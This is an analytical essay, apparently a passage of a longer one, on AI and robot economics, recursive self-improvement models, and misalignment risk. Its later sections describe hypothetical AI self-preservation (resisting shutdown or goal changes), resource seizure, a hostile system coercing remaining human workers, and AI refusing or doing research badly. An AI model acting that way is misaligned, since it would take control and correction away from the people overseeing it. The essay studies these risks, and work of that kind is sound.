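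Brooks would put the limit much earlier. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that today's machines may be about four times as large as they need to be to lift what people lift, so their price might eventually fall by a factor of four. On the middle assumption, robots would reach that price after six doublings, and the doubling time would stop falling at three months. But cheap robot labour could also cut the cost of assembling robots and of mining and processing their materials, so Brooks's limit is probably too strict. It is still a good reason not to expect robots to get cheaper the way computer chips did.

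### Why one slow task can hold back the rest

A strawberry farm that picked for free wouldn't sell unlimited strawberries, because somebody would still have to pack and deliver them. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. At an elasticity of 0.5, total output Y is the harmonic mean of the output x of each of N equally important tasks:

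Y = N / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x_N)

Suppose there are 100 tasks, each with an output of 1, so Y is 1. Machines then make the output of 90 tasks free and unlimited. For those tasks 1/x falls to zero, but each of the other ten still adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction. Total output therefore rises only tenfold, to 100/10 = 10, if the number of workers on each remaining task stays the same.

But the workers from the 90 automated tasks now have nothing to do. If they spread out evenly over the other ten, each of those tasks gets ten times as many workers and produces ten times as much. The bottom of the fraction becomes 10 × 1/10 = 1, and total output is 100. In general, until every task is automated, output is limited by the share f of tasks that still need people. It can rise at most 1/f-fold if the displaced workers don't move to those tasks, and 1/f²-fold if they all do. With f at 1%, those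 limits are 100-fold and 10,000-fold.

In 2018, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied this effect in a growth model. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) explains that growth in the model can stay limited even when automation is nearly complete, because essential tasks that resist improvement hold the economy back. Under certain conditions, the model can also produce runaway growth if AI automates research.

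By the same arithmetic, automating the last tasks increases growth the most. Suppose that machines take over 1% of the original tasks every year and all the displaced workers move to the remaining ones. The economy grows by about 2% in the first year and 4% a year once half the tasks are automated. Growth first reaches 30% a year, Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for explosive growth, in the 93rd year, when the remaining share of tasks falls from 8% to 7%. Explosive growth could therefore follow decades of slower growth.

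An elasticity of 0.5 is plausible but uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the US economy, but those figures measure how well capital substitutes for labour, which is only a rough guide to how well one task substitutes for another. If the elasticity were one-third and a quarter of tasks could not be automated, output could rise at most eightfold. The assumption of free, unlimited output also exaggerates the gains. With an elasticity of 0.5, if machines made 90% of tasks ten times as productive and nobody changed jobs, output would rise about fivefold.

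Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to explosive growth and consider none of them decisive. They estimate that the world could expand its output about a hundredfold before land and energy ran out. That would take about 18 years at 30% annual growth, so these limits would eventually end explosive growth but not prevent it. Regulation might slow growth, but they point out that smugglers took textile machinery out of England during the Industrial Revolution despite an export ban.

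They consider slow automation of physical work one of the more compelling objections. A 10,000-fold rise in output means growth of about 12% a year if it takes 80 years, and 36% if it takes 30. They think 30 to 40 years is about the longest likely delay. But they base the cost of an artificial worker on the price of computing and leave out the cost of the robot, so their case is stronger for office work than for farming or mining. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and warn against confidence in that number.

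Lee's last 1% affects self-sufficiency very differently. If the people disappeared from the economy in which machines do 99% of tasks and output has risen 10,000-fold, output in the remaining 1% of tasks would fall to zero, and so would total output. That economy would be very rich but would not have reached adequacy. It would reach adequacy as soon as machines could do the remaining tasks at all. If they did each one at a thousandth of the original human rate, total output without people would be a tenth of what it was before automation began.

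### AI as normal technology

In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people will be slow to use machines even for tasks the machines can do. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, and to spread in a similar way. In slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides this process into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals start using them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work.

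Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion happens when those people change how they work. Almost a year after OpenAI put its first "thinking" models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, a majority of doctors used AI, but only about 12% used it for help with diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

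More recent figures support the same conclusion, though less strongly. In *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, it would reach half in a little under five years. Among the largest companies, McKinsey found that many more were scaling up their use of agents than a year earlier, but that the share whose earnings AI had affected had not increased. Businesses are adopting AI products quickly but changing how they operate much more slowly.

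However, averages across the economy are weak evidence about the companies that make AI. Cotra's forecast requires chipmakers, power companies and robot factories to change quickly, but not hospitals or law firms. Some of these companies have a lot of money and a strong reason to hurry. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that they also face outside limits, such as building permits and grid connections, which a better model can't provide.

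This is part of a broader point that capability isn't the same as power. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on what AI can do in the world lie outside the AI, and that it can't remove them by improving its own design, so they don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence. They admit in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

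oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. The reply warns that AI may be very different from a normal technology, which makes good governance and technical safety work urgent. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes after the historical comparison. When machines replaced muscles in the Industrial Revolution, people moved to work that used their brains. If machines replace brains as well, it is unclear what work people would move to. This is a good objection to using history as a guide to jobs, but it doesn't show that the change would be fast. An unprecedented technology could still take decades to spread.

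### Limited effects and limited ability

The bottleneck argument implies a limit on how much AI adds to the economy, but not on how capable AI becomes. If total output is the harmonic mean of productivity across tasks, machines could become infinitely good at 90% of tasks while output rose only tenfold. GPT-6 Astra can solve research-level mathematics problems while strawberry robots lag behind human pickers, and growth statistics might look almost the same with a much weaker model. Narayanan and Kapoor agree on this point, predicting slow effects even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly.

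They also regard superintelligence as incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They think there are few real-world mental tasks at which AI could beat trained people as thoroughly as it does at chess. As tests of this view, they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

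The second prediction now looks less likely to hold. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving money to charity isn't clearly against a donor's interests, so Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about the narrower claim, which concerns persuading people to act against their own interests. But the result counts against the idea that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion.

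The protection that the remaining human jobs offer depends on how many people they require. AI that killed everyone before it became self-sufficient would soon stop working. Cotra therefore wants someone to map every step of AI production and track how many people the whole process needs. Her guess for today is tens of millions. If the number fell to a few thousand or a few hundred, a hostile system might coerce that many people or find enough willing helpers. Lee's last 1% of tasks might still require people at that point, but this would do little to protect everyone else.

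## Automating AI research

AI research happens mostly on computers, so clumsy or unreliable robots do little to delay its automation. When AIs do this research, advances also lead directly to AIs that are better at it. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good made an argument from this that people still use. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, quotes the main passage. Good imagines an "ultraintelligent" machine, far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so it could design even better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

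Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the explosion doesn't follow, because improvements may get harder to find. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and the gains keep halving. Every machine is better than its designer, but none is ever more than 22% better than the first. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask when progress would become a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips.

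### What a better fruit picker contributes

Automating AI research could turn gradual progress into fast progress, because an AI that is better at research can work on its own successor. Automating a job like strawberry picking could not have this effect, since a better picking machine only brings in more strawberries, which don't help anyone design the next machine.

A berry-picking robot can still help AI research indirectly. Its maker may spend the profits on chips, its recordings may help to train a general robot policy such as π0.7, and engineers may reuse a learning method they first developed for berries. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, more capable AI raises economic output, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. They expect these economic loops to be slower than the one in which AI speeds up AI research directly. AI companies get most of their budgets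 from investors rather than sales, so investors who expect farm robots to be profitable could fund chips before the robots earn anything.

### A model of research that feeds on itself

Most economists who study the question adapt a model of invention that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of AI software, measured for instance by how much work a fixed number of chips can do, and let L be research effort. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the model in this form:

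growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × L^λ

The constant θ only sets the overall pace. β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, every time software gets twice as good, the same research effort improves it at half the previous rate. λ describes how much it helps to add more effort, and is below 1 if additional researchers mostly repeat each other's work.

While people do the research, L depends on hiring. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, L rises in proportion to A, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

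Here are two cases with β = 1, in which the first doubling takes a month:

| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | 1.23 times |
| Second doubling | 26 days | 37 days |
| Tenth doubling | 9 days | 6.5 months |
| Ten doublings in total (about a thousandfold) | 5.8 months | 30 months |

With λ = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight months. Ord treats such a result as a sign that some limit the model leaves out must take effect before then. With λ = 0.7, progress slows from the start, but software still gets a thousand times better in two and a half years.

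The one-month starting figure comes from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. They estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and guess that full automation of the research would cut this to a month or two by greatly increasing the number of researchers. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running it, so the chips used to train one could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, and within a few years millions.

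Eth and Davidson allow that the earliest systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. If so, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. They expect this ratio to fall soon afterwards.

### Estimates of the returns

The model's outcome depends on whether the ratio r = λ/β is above or below 1. This ratio is the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles. Researchers can estimate it from past data, before AI does any of the work. Eth and Davidson collect Epoch AI's central estimates for several kinds of software, and Epoch AI also gives figures for the whole US economy.

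| Field | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| Chess (the Stockfish program) | 0.83 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 3.5 |
| US economy as a whole | 0.25 to 0.32 |

Epoch AI trusts the chess estimate most, because Stockfish's developers publish how much each change improves its play and how many tests they run. The chess figure's standard error is 0.15, so the true value could easily be slightly above 1. For each of the other programs, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement and a count of people publishing on the subject. The estimate for computer vision could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4. It also measures how efficiently researchers can train a system, but the model depends on how efficiently they can run one.

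Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about returns than the table suggests. They add improvements that the efficiency figures miss, such as better prompting, better fine-tuning and entirely new abilities, and arrive at a best guess of 1 to 4. They then reduce this to between 0.5 and 2, because software has so far improved while researchers were getting more and more chips, and their scenario holds the number of chips fixed. (They set λ to 1 and let β do all the work, so at r = 0.7 each doubling takes 35% longer than the last instead of 23%.)

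A range of 0.5 to 2 includes both cases in the model, so we can't tell from the historical data which one holds. Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* that such estimates rest on weak data and misspecified models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment that would give research teams randomly assigned amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. They admit it would be expensive, and suggest that companies could instead ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff or twice the chips.

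### A million researchers and the same number of chips

AI researchers need chips to test whether a new training method works, which the model above leaves out. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If AI multiplied the number of researchers a thousandfold but the supply of chips didn't keep up, they would have many ideas but would have to wait a long time to test them.

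Suppose that research effort is the square root of researchers × experiments. With λ = 1.2 and β = 1, and the number of experiments fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A^(0.6−1). Each doubling of A now takes 1.32 times as long as the last, so growth slows instead of accelerating. If thinking can't replace experiments at all, research effort stops rising, and each doubling eventually takes twice as long as the one before. Experiments limit research in the same way that packing and delivery limit a farm that picks for free.

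However, better software can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If every doubling of A lets researchers run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, the square root no longer slows them down, and each doubling again takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to design better tests, stop failing ones early and catch mistakes before using any chips. They also note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from trial models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

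Small experiments may not reveal what works at full size. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that software progress was about 2.5-fold a year for large models and 1.5-fold for small ones. Some methods help only when a lot of computing power is available. A company with a fixed number of chips would then get less from each new idea, however many ideas its AI had. But researchers may have concentrated on these methods because they knew more chips were coming, and might find methods that need less computing power if they had to. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power for experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

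Ord focuses on the time it takes to go round the loop once, which he calls the generation time. If training a new model takes three months, there are only four generations in a year. Even if each were ten times better than the last, a 10,000-fold gain over the year, capability would not become infinite by any fixed date. The generation time would have to shrink towards zero for that to happen. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite by a fixed date, a possibility the standard model leaves out.

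Companies could shorten training runs by using part of each efficiency gain for speed instead of a bigger model. In Eth and Davidson's example, a method that makes training 30 times more efficient could make the next run three times shorter and still leave a tenfold gain for a bigger model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. That seems reasonable for the first few rounds, but runs can't keep getting shorter for ever, and Ord expects the fastest growth to end when they stop shrinking.

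### How much research AI did in 2026

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the same standard would produce the same number elsewhere. Still, an increase this large in six months is hard to explain by lenient ratings alone.

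Anthropic has also found no sustained twofold speed-up, but this is not very surprising. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), because the human part limits the overall speed, as it does when a trading program waits for its human overseer. Claude presumably helps with the other 74% too, so the true speed-up could be higher, but AI can take over a large share of the work long before research as a whole doubles in speed.

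Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1: the return to research, the gain in research for each gain in AI capability, and the gain in capability for each gain in software. They set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The index has risen about 6.5 points with each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, and they assume that better software helps as much as more compute. Progress would therefore sustain itself if each extra point on the index made research at least 15% more productive (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15).

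They then estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. That is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching it would have taken a gain of roughly tenfold. They conclude in the abstract that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" but seems to be getting stronger.

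Some of the errors in this estimate make the feedback look stronger than it is. People tend to overrate how much a tool helps them, and METR's survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be about 4% a point. Human labour is also only part of what research needs, so an engineer who works four times as fast doesn't make the company's research go four times as fast. (The fourfold figure also comes from users of Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so the numbers don't quite match.)

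The threshold is also uncertain and could be much lower. One estimate the paper cites is that software improves tenfold a year, not threefold. If that is right and research effort has only tripled, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the fourfold gain would be enough. With METR's figures, the gain would still be too small. It therefore seems more likely than not that progress isn't yet self-sustaining, but this conclusion depends on a survey and a few growth rates that nobody outside the companies can check.

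Other evidence suggests stronger feedback. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic compared Claude's choices about what to do next in a research project with those of its researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as some of the best evidence for acceleration.

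Choosing the next step is easier than producing research that experts accept. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and scientists may be hard to please about their own subject. Still, the cases suggest that agents are better at carrying out experiments than at deciding what the results are worth.

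Companies can truthfully say that AI has begun to improve itself even though all of this remains unresolved. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a note on the larger paper, point out that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for progress that no longer needs people. They list several ways an acceleration might fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

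### Intelligence and its surroundings

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that Good misunderstood intelligence. Chollet sees the brain as only one part of a system that also includes a body, an upbringing and a culture. He suggests that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He also argues that exceptionally intelligent people rarely achieve exceptional things, because their circumstances limit them, and that no person has ever designed something more intelligent than themselves. In his view, civilisation makes people more capable over many generations, through books, tools and institutions, so improving one brain or program wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion.

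Chollet's argument is a good objection to Musk's strawberry picker, which works alone and has only a field to learn from. It works less well against an AI company. Thousands of copies of a model can read the same papers, share their results and use the same chips as the human staff, so they already have most of the environment in which AI research takes place. In their case, the argument supports only the narrower claim that they will need many experiments and a lot of contact with the world to make progress.

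Chollet also observes that science advances at a steady pace even though the number of scientists has grown enormously. This point is central to *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that ideas get harder to find, so each improvement to AI should take more research than the last. His evidence includes a study by Nicholas Bloom and other economists, who found that keeping computer chips improving at their usual rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

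Bloom's figure shows that returns diminish, but not that they diminish fast enough to prevent an explosion. Over about four decades, research effort on chips doubled roughly four times (2⁴ = 16), while the number of components on a chip doubled about twenty times. That makes r about 5, far above the threshold of 1, and Eth and Davidson give the same figure for the processors used in AI. Progress in chips did not become explosive, because better chips did not produce more chip researchers. Thorstad is right that β is greater than zero, but that is already an assumption of the model. To show that progress would slow after automation, he would need evidence that β is larger than λ for AI software. The chess estimate of 0.83 supports him more directly than the history of chips does.

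He also makes an argument that is harder to answer. Exponential increases in computing power have often produced only steady gains in what computers can do, such as a fixed number of extra rating points in chess for each doubling. AI seems to behave similarly, since each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's index. An explosion in software might therefore produce only a modest gain in measured intelligence. Whether its effects would also be modest depends on how much difference each point makes. If each point made research 9% more productive, a hundred points would make it more than 5,000 times as productive, but no one knows whether the effect of a point stays the same, rises or falls over such a range.

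Ord's related criticism is that when A stands for efficiency, an "explosion" in the models produces a huge number of AI researchers but none that are more intelligent. He thinks this makes the models something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter.

### Data and hardware as limits

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) starts from a formula in Bostrom's book: the rate at which a system's intelligence I increases equals the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. If effort rises with intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall also considers cases where recalcitrance rises. If effort is 3I + 1 and recalcitrance is I + 1, for example, the rate of increase is 2 when I is 1 and never reaches 3 however intelligent the system gets, so growth is steady and slower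 than exponential.

Benthall argues that purely internal self-improvement soon runs out. His argument concerns prediction, which he sees as an essential part of intelligence. A system that learns by updating its beliefs from data could try to improve in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are perfect, and faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It can't sensibly improve the beliefs it starts with, because any good reason to change them would have to come from data. And it can't get more data just by thinking, because data comes from the outside world. Benthall concludes that people who worry about AI should pay more attention to who controls data and hardware.

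The first two limits are real but may be a long way off. Perfect calculation would mean weighing every possible explanation of the data, which no machine comes close to doing, and Benthall doesn't estimate how far below the limit present systems are. Starting beliefs are also less of an obstacle in practice. When engineers change the design of a neural network, they change what it learns easily, much like giving it different starting beliefs. They find better designs by trial and error, which AI could also do.

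Data is the more serious limit. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote a sceptic who says that most ways of improving current AI look like adding more data, which "doesn't seem like a recipe for recursive self-improvement". They reply that a new method could make AI self-improving at any moment, but this only restates the possibility. Cunningham and colleagues give better evidence on both sides. They cite an argument that most apparent progress in algorithms has really been progress in data. Better filtering of internet text can probably help only once. But companies now also train models on tasks that are scored automatically, and AI could help write more of these.

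For mathematics and programming, this could supply almost unlimited practice. It helps much less with strawberries, because a simulated plant contains only the facts about real plants that its makers already knew. Benthall admits that his argument isn't decisive, and he was writing about a system that improves itself without outside help. A company can remove some of the limits he describes by buying chips, paying for data and running robots, but only as fast as facilities can be built and crops can grow.

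### Research or the whole economy

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), argue that most of the economic benefit of AI will come from automating ordinary work across the economy, because research accounts for less of growth than people tend to assume. They also argue that research is hard to automate because it takes more than abstract reasoning. A researcher has to plan over months, use many kinds of software, deal with colleagues and notice when something looks wrong. By the time AI can do all of this, they think, it will be able to do many other jobs too.

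If they are right, a laboratory is less likely to race ahead of an unchanged world. The gradual route to superintelligence is more likely, because much of the improvement in AI would then come from the money and data generated by thousands of ordinary jobs, including a little from fruit picking.

The case against them is that AI could do research-level mathematics before it could pick fruit, and that AI companies have strong reasons to automate their own work first. Automating most research tasks may also be enough, since research could go up to ten times as fast even if people still did a tenth of the work. Much would then depend on which tenth was left, and the rejected papers suggest that it could be judging what is worth doing.

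Cunningham and colleagues think that in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in a narrow range of abilities than in a broad one. AI could get rapidly better at tasks with quick, automatic checks, including much of programming and mathematics, and barely improve at messier work. Using AI to improve AI could also produce only what they call a growth spurt, which ends when the parts of training that AI can't improve become the bottleneck. But a narrow system might discover something of general use, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples, and the progress would then spread to other abilities.

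Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, suggests that AI systems might have their own reasons not to build more capable successors. Like people, they would risk creating a system that has different goals and is too strong to control. This could matter if an agent with its own goals were deciding whether to improve itself. It matters less while companies make the decision and pay for AI research as they would for any other work. An agent might still refuse or do the work badly, but the company could use a different one.

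### Would progress stop near human level?

Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect progress to end soon after AI matches the best people. If it did, even rapid progress would be less alarming. Humans were the first animals clever enough to do science, but that doesn't make them the cleverest possible. People differ greatly in mental ability, and societies still gain from larger populations and more specialisation, so there is no sign of a limit nearby. Eth and Davidson also expect that training the first fully automated researchers will take far more computation than a human brain performs while growing up, which would leave a lot of room for improvement.

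A critic can reply that AI learns mostly from what people have written, and that a perfect imitation of human experts would be no better than they are. This is true of imitation alone, but AlphaGo improved further by playing against itself, which worked because the rules of Go determine the winner. There seems to be no particular reason for AI to stop improving at human level on tasks with a reliable score. It might stay close to the best humans for much longer on tasks that only people can judge, or whose results take years to arrive, such as a farm's long-term planning or a country's economic policy.

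The limit could therefore differ from one field to another. Superintelligence would need progress in slow and messy fields as well as in mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI could not do much better than trained people at most real-world tasks, and they may be right about some of these fields. But even if AI could do no better than a top researcher there, a million copies working day and night and sharing everything they learned could do things that no human institution can, provided they had enough chips and could run enough experiments.

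### Progress without an explosion

The argument about dangerous superintelligence needs AI to get well past human level, which steady progress could achieve without an intelligence explosion. Salib accepts that people might build dangerous superintelligent systems without any help from AI. If software efficiency kept doubling every six months, as it does now, it would increase a thousandfold in five years and a millionfold in ten.

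But the present rate of progress depends on adding more researchers and chips every year. In the model with β = 1, a company that stopped adding them would see its software double in six months, then in a year, then in two years, and ten doublings would take more than 500 years. If AI did all the research and the first doubling again took six months, ten doublings would take about 15 years with λ at only 0.7, which is too low for an explosion. Feedback too weak to accelerate progress can therefore still sustain it long after a human workforce of fixed size would have almost stopped making any.

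The critics' best estimates therefore tend to imply that superintelligence would arrive more slowly, rather than that the argument fails. If r is 0.83, as in computer chess, research by AI gradually slows down and there is no explosion, though AI may still improve a great deal first. AI would stay near human level indefinitely only if r were much lower than that, experiments and data were very hard to replace, or the abilities themselves had a ceiling. An explosion would mostly change how long people had to notice what was happening, since a thousandfold improvement might take six months with one and fifteen years without.

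## How capable systems could become dangerous

Very capable AI could do no harm, whether it arrives in six months or in fifteen years. The danger premise therefore needs a reason why such a system would act against people. The usual reason is misalignment, which means that a system pursues ends its makers or users did not intend. Musk's strawberry picker follows its goal exactly, but it is still misaligned in this sense because the people who asked for strawberries did not intend it to end civilisation.

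### The strawberry goal, piece by piece

The strawberry picker is dangerous because it has a fixed aim that no number of strawberries can satisfy, it can plan, and it would pick more if it had more land, electricity and money and if nobody ever switched it off.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot would resist being shut down and try to acquire resources unless its designers took precautions. It can't win games while it is off, and it would win more of them with better hardware.

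Bostrom built a larger argument on this idea, which the legal philosopher John Danaher sets out on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. It combines three theses. One is that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Another, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The third, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that certain sub-goals, including getting more resources, would be useful to a superintelligence whatever its final goal. People consist of usable matter and depend on land and energy that the system could put to other uses, so it might have both the power and a reason to cause human extinction.

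A real picking robot has only one of the four features.

| | Musk's picker | The apple robot | A system told to run the farm for profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed aim | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the grower changes it |
| No limit on quantity | Yes | No, an empty orchard satisfies it | Yes |
| Planning | On any subject, over any period | Arm movements over a few seconds | Over several seasons |
| Can use resources or protect itself | Yes | No | Yes, through money and contracts |

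The apple robot's software contains nothing about land, money or the off switch. A picker trained to earn a point per berry would also have an unlimited aim, but it would have no wider plans. Nearly all the danger is in the right-hand column.

Pinker thinks that people who argue as Bostrom does confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. In *Enlightenment Now* he writes that goals are separate from intelligence, and that the two seem to go together only because humans got both from natural selection, a competitive process. Bostrom agrees that they are separate, which is what the orthogonality thesis asserts. But the rest of his argument doesn't depend on a drive to dominate. A system that cared only about strawberries would have the same reason to acquire land as a strawberry grower. Pinker is right that greater intelligence alone wouldn't make a system hostile. The system would also need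 an aim that more land or power could serve.

Chiang made a different objection in the essay that compared Musk's strawberry picker to a start-up. He found it odd that a machine could solve problems beyond any human yet be unable to step back and ask whether its plan was a good idea, as most adults have done. He called this missing ability insight. The best reply is that the picker could ask the question and answer yes, even if it knew people would hate the result, because its only standard for a good idea is the number of strawberries. Omohundro adds that such a system would have a reason to prevent changes to its goal, because a future version with a different goal would pick fewer strawberries.

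Chiang's point is stronger against the idea that an AI would misunderstand its instructions. Current language models usually interpret a request for strawberries as the person intended, but they don't always act on that interpretation.

### "Fill these trays"

Suppose the grower tells a very capable system to fill 100 trays by six o'clock. The system could try to seize all the farmland in the county. It would have a 10% chance of multiplying the harvest by 100, and a 90% chance of being shut down before it picked anything.

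A system that maximises strawberries would take the gamble, because it yields ten ordinary harvests on average (0.1 × 100). The system with 100 trays to fill would choose ordinary picking, because that succeeds, say, 99% of the time and the gamble only 10%. It also has no use for extra land after six o'clock.

A bounded goal makes drastic plans much less attractive, but it doesn't restrict the means. If the system tries to make success as likely as possible, it can still raise its chances by one percentage point, perhaps by taking the neighbour's robots or locking the gate so that nobody interrupts. The grower could instead tell it to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. Ordinary picking would then be good enough, but so would taking the neighbour's robots, and the grower would need a separate rule against that.

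Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, thinks most AI systems will have short-term goals. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she compares them to a chess player who cares most about winning the current timed game, and so shouldn't spend that time raising money to invest in better chess. Humans rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so she sees limited commercial demand for AI that does.

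Grace also doubts that useful AI has to maximise anything. A robot built from a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway, might tidy a house quite reliably. It would never look for strange new ways to do it, and nothing in it would lead it to become more single-minded. Grace calls such machines weak pseudo-agents. She thinks the market may favour them, because a system that pursues its objective too zealously causes small problems for its owner long before it causes large ones. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

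This describes today's orchard robots very well. It fits a system that manages a harvest less well, because growers would pay for such a system largely to handle problems nobody listed in advance, which means finding new routes to a goal. Grace accepts that weak pseudo-agents would be worse at this. She also expects the market to settle on more agency than is good for society, since other people bear some of the harm. Her argument gives good reason to think that most systems will be fairly mild, but a few exceptions might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

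### How close is close enough?

Grace also questions whether an AI's values have to match human values exactly. People disagree about what matters, even after long reflection, yet few regard a future run by other people as a catastrophe. An AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse. Training might bring an AI's values within that range. Image generators learn what faces look like from examples, and they almost never leave out an essential feature such as the nose. People make that kind of mistake when they list human values from memory.

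The comparison is flawed because an image generator draws typical faces, while a powerful planner looks for the best plan it can find. Suppose a system has learned to judge farm plans correctly except for one plan in 10,000, which it rates far too highly. Someone who uses it to compare ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of including a bad one. A planner that searches a million plans will find about a hundred, and will probably choose one of them because they are at the top of its list. The same small error therefore matters more as the search gets more powerful.

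A company could limit the search or have people review the chosen plan, and either would probably be enough for a strawberry farm. Grace's argument is convincing for systems that imitate sensible plans, but less so for those that optimise hard for the best score.

### From logical possibility to experiments

Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin, writing in Communications of the ACM, objected that nearly all of this rests on "mere logical possibility". They were discussing Bostrom's paperclip machine, which has the same structure as the strawberry picker. They found no contradiction in the idea, but pointed out that many other disasters are logically possible too. Scientists understand the mechanisms behind climate change and gene editing well enough to estimate the risks, but they lack that understanding of superintelligence. Dubhashi and Lappin thought the probability of superintelligence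 was exceedingly small for the foreseeable future. They considered job losses the real danger, and cited reports that automation could eliminate up to half of the jobs in some Western economies within a few decades.

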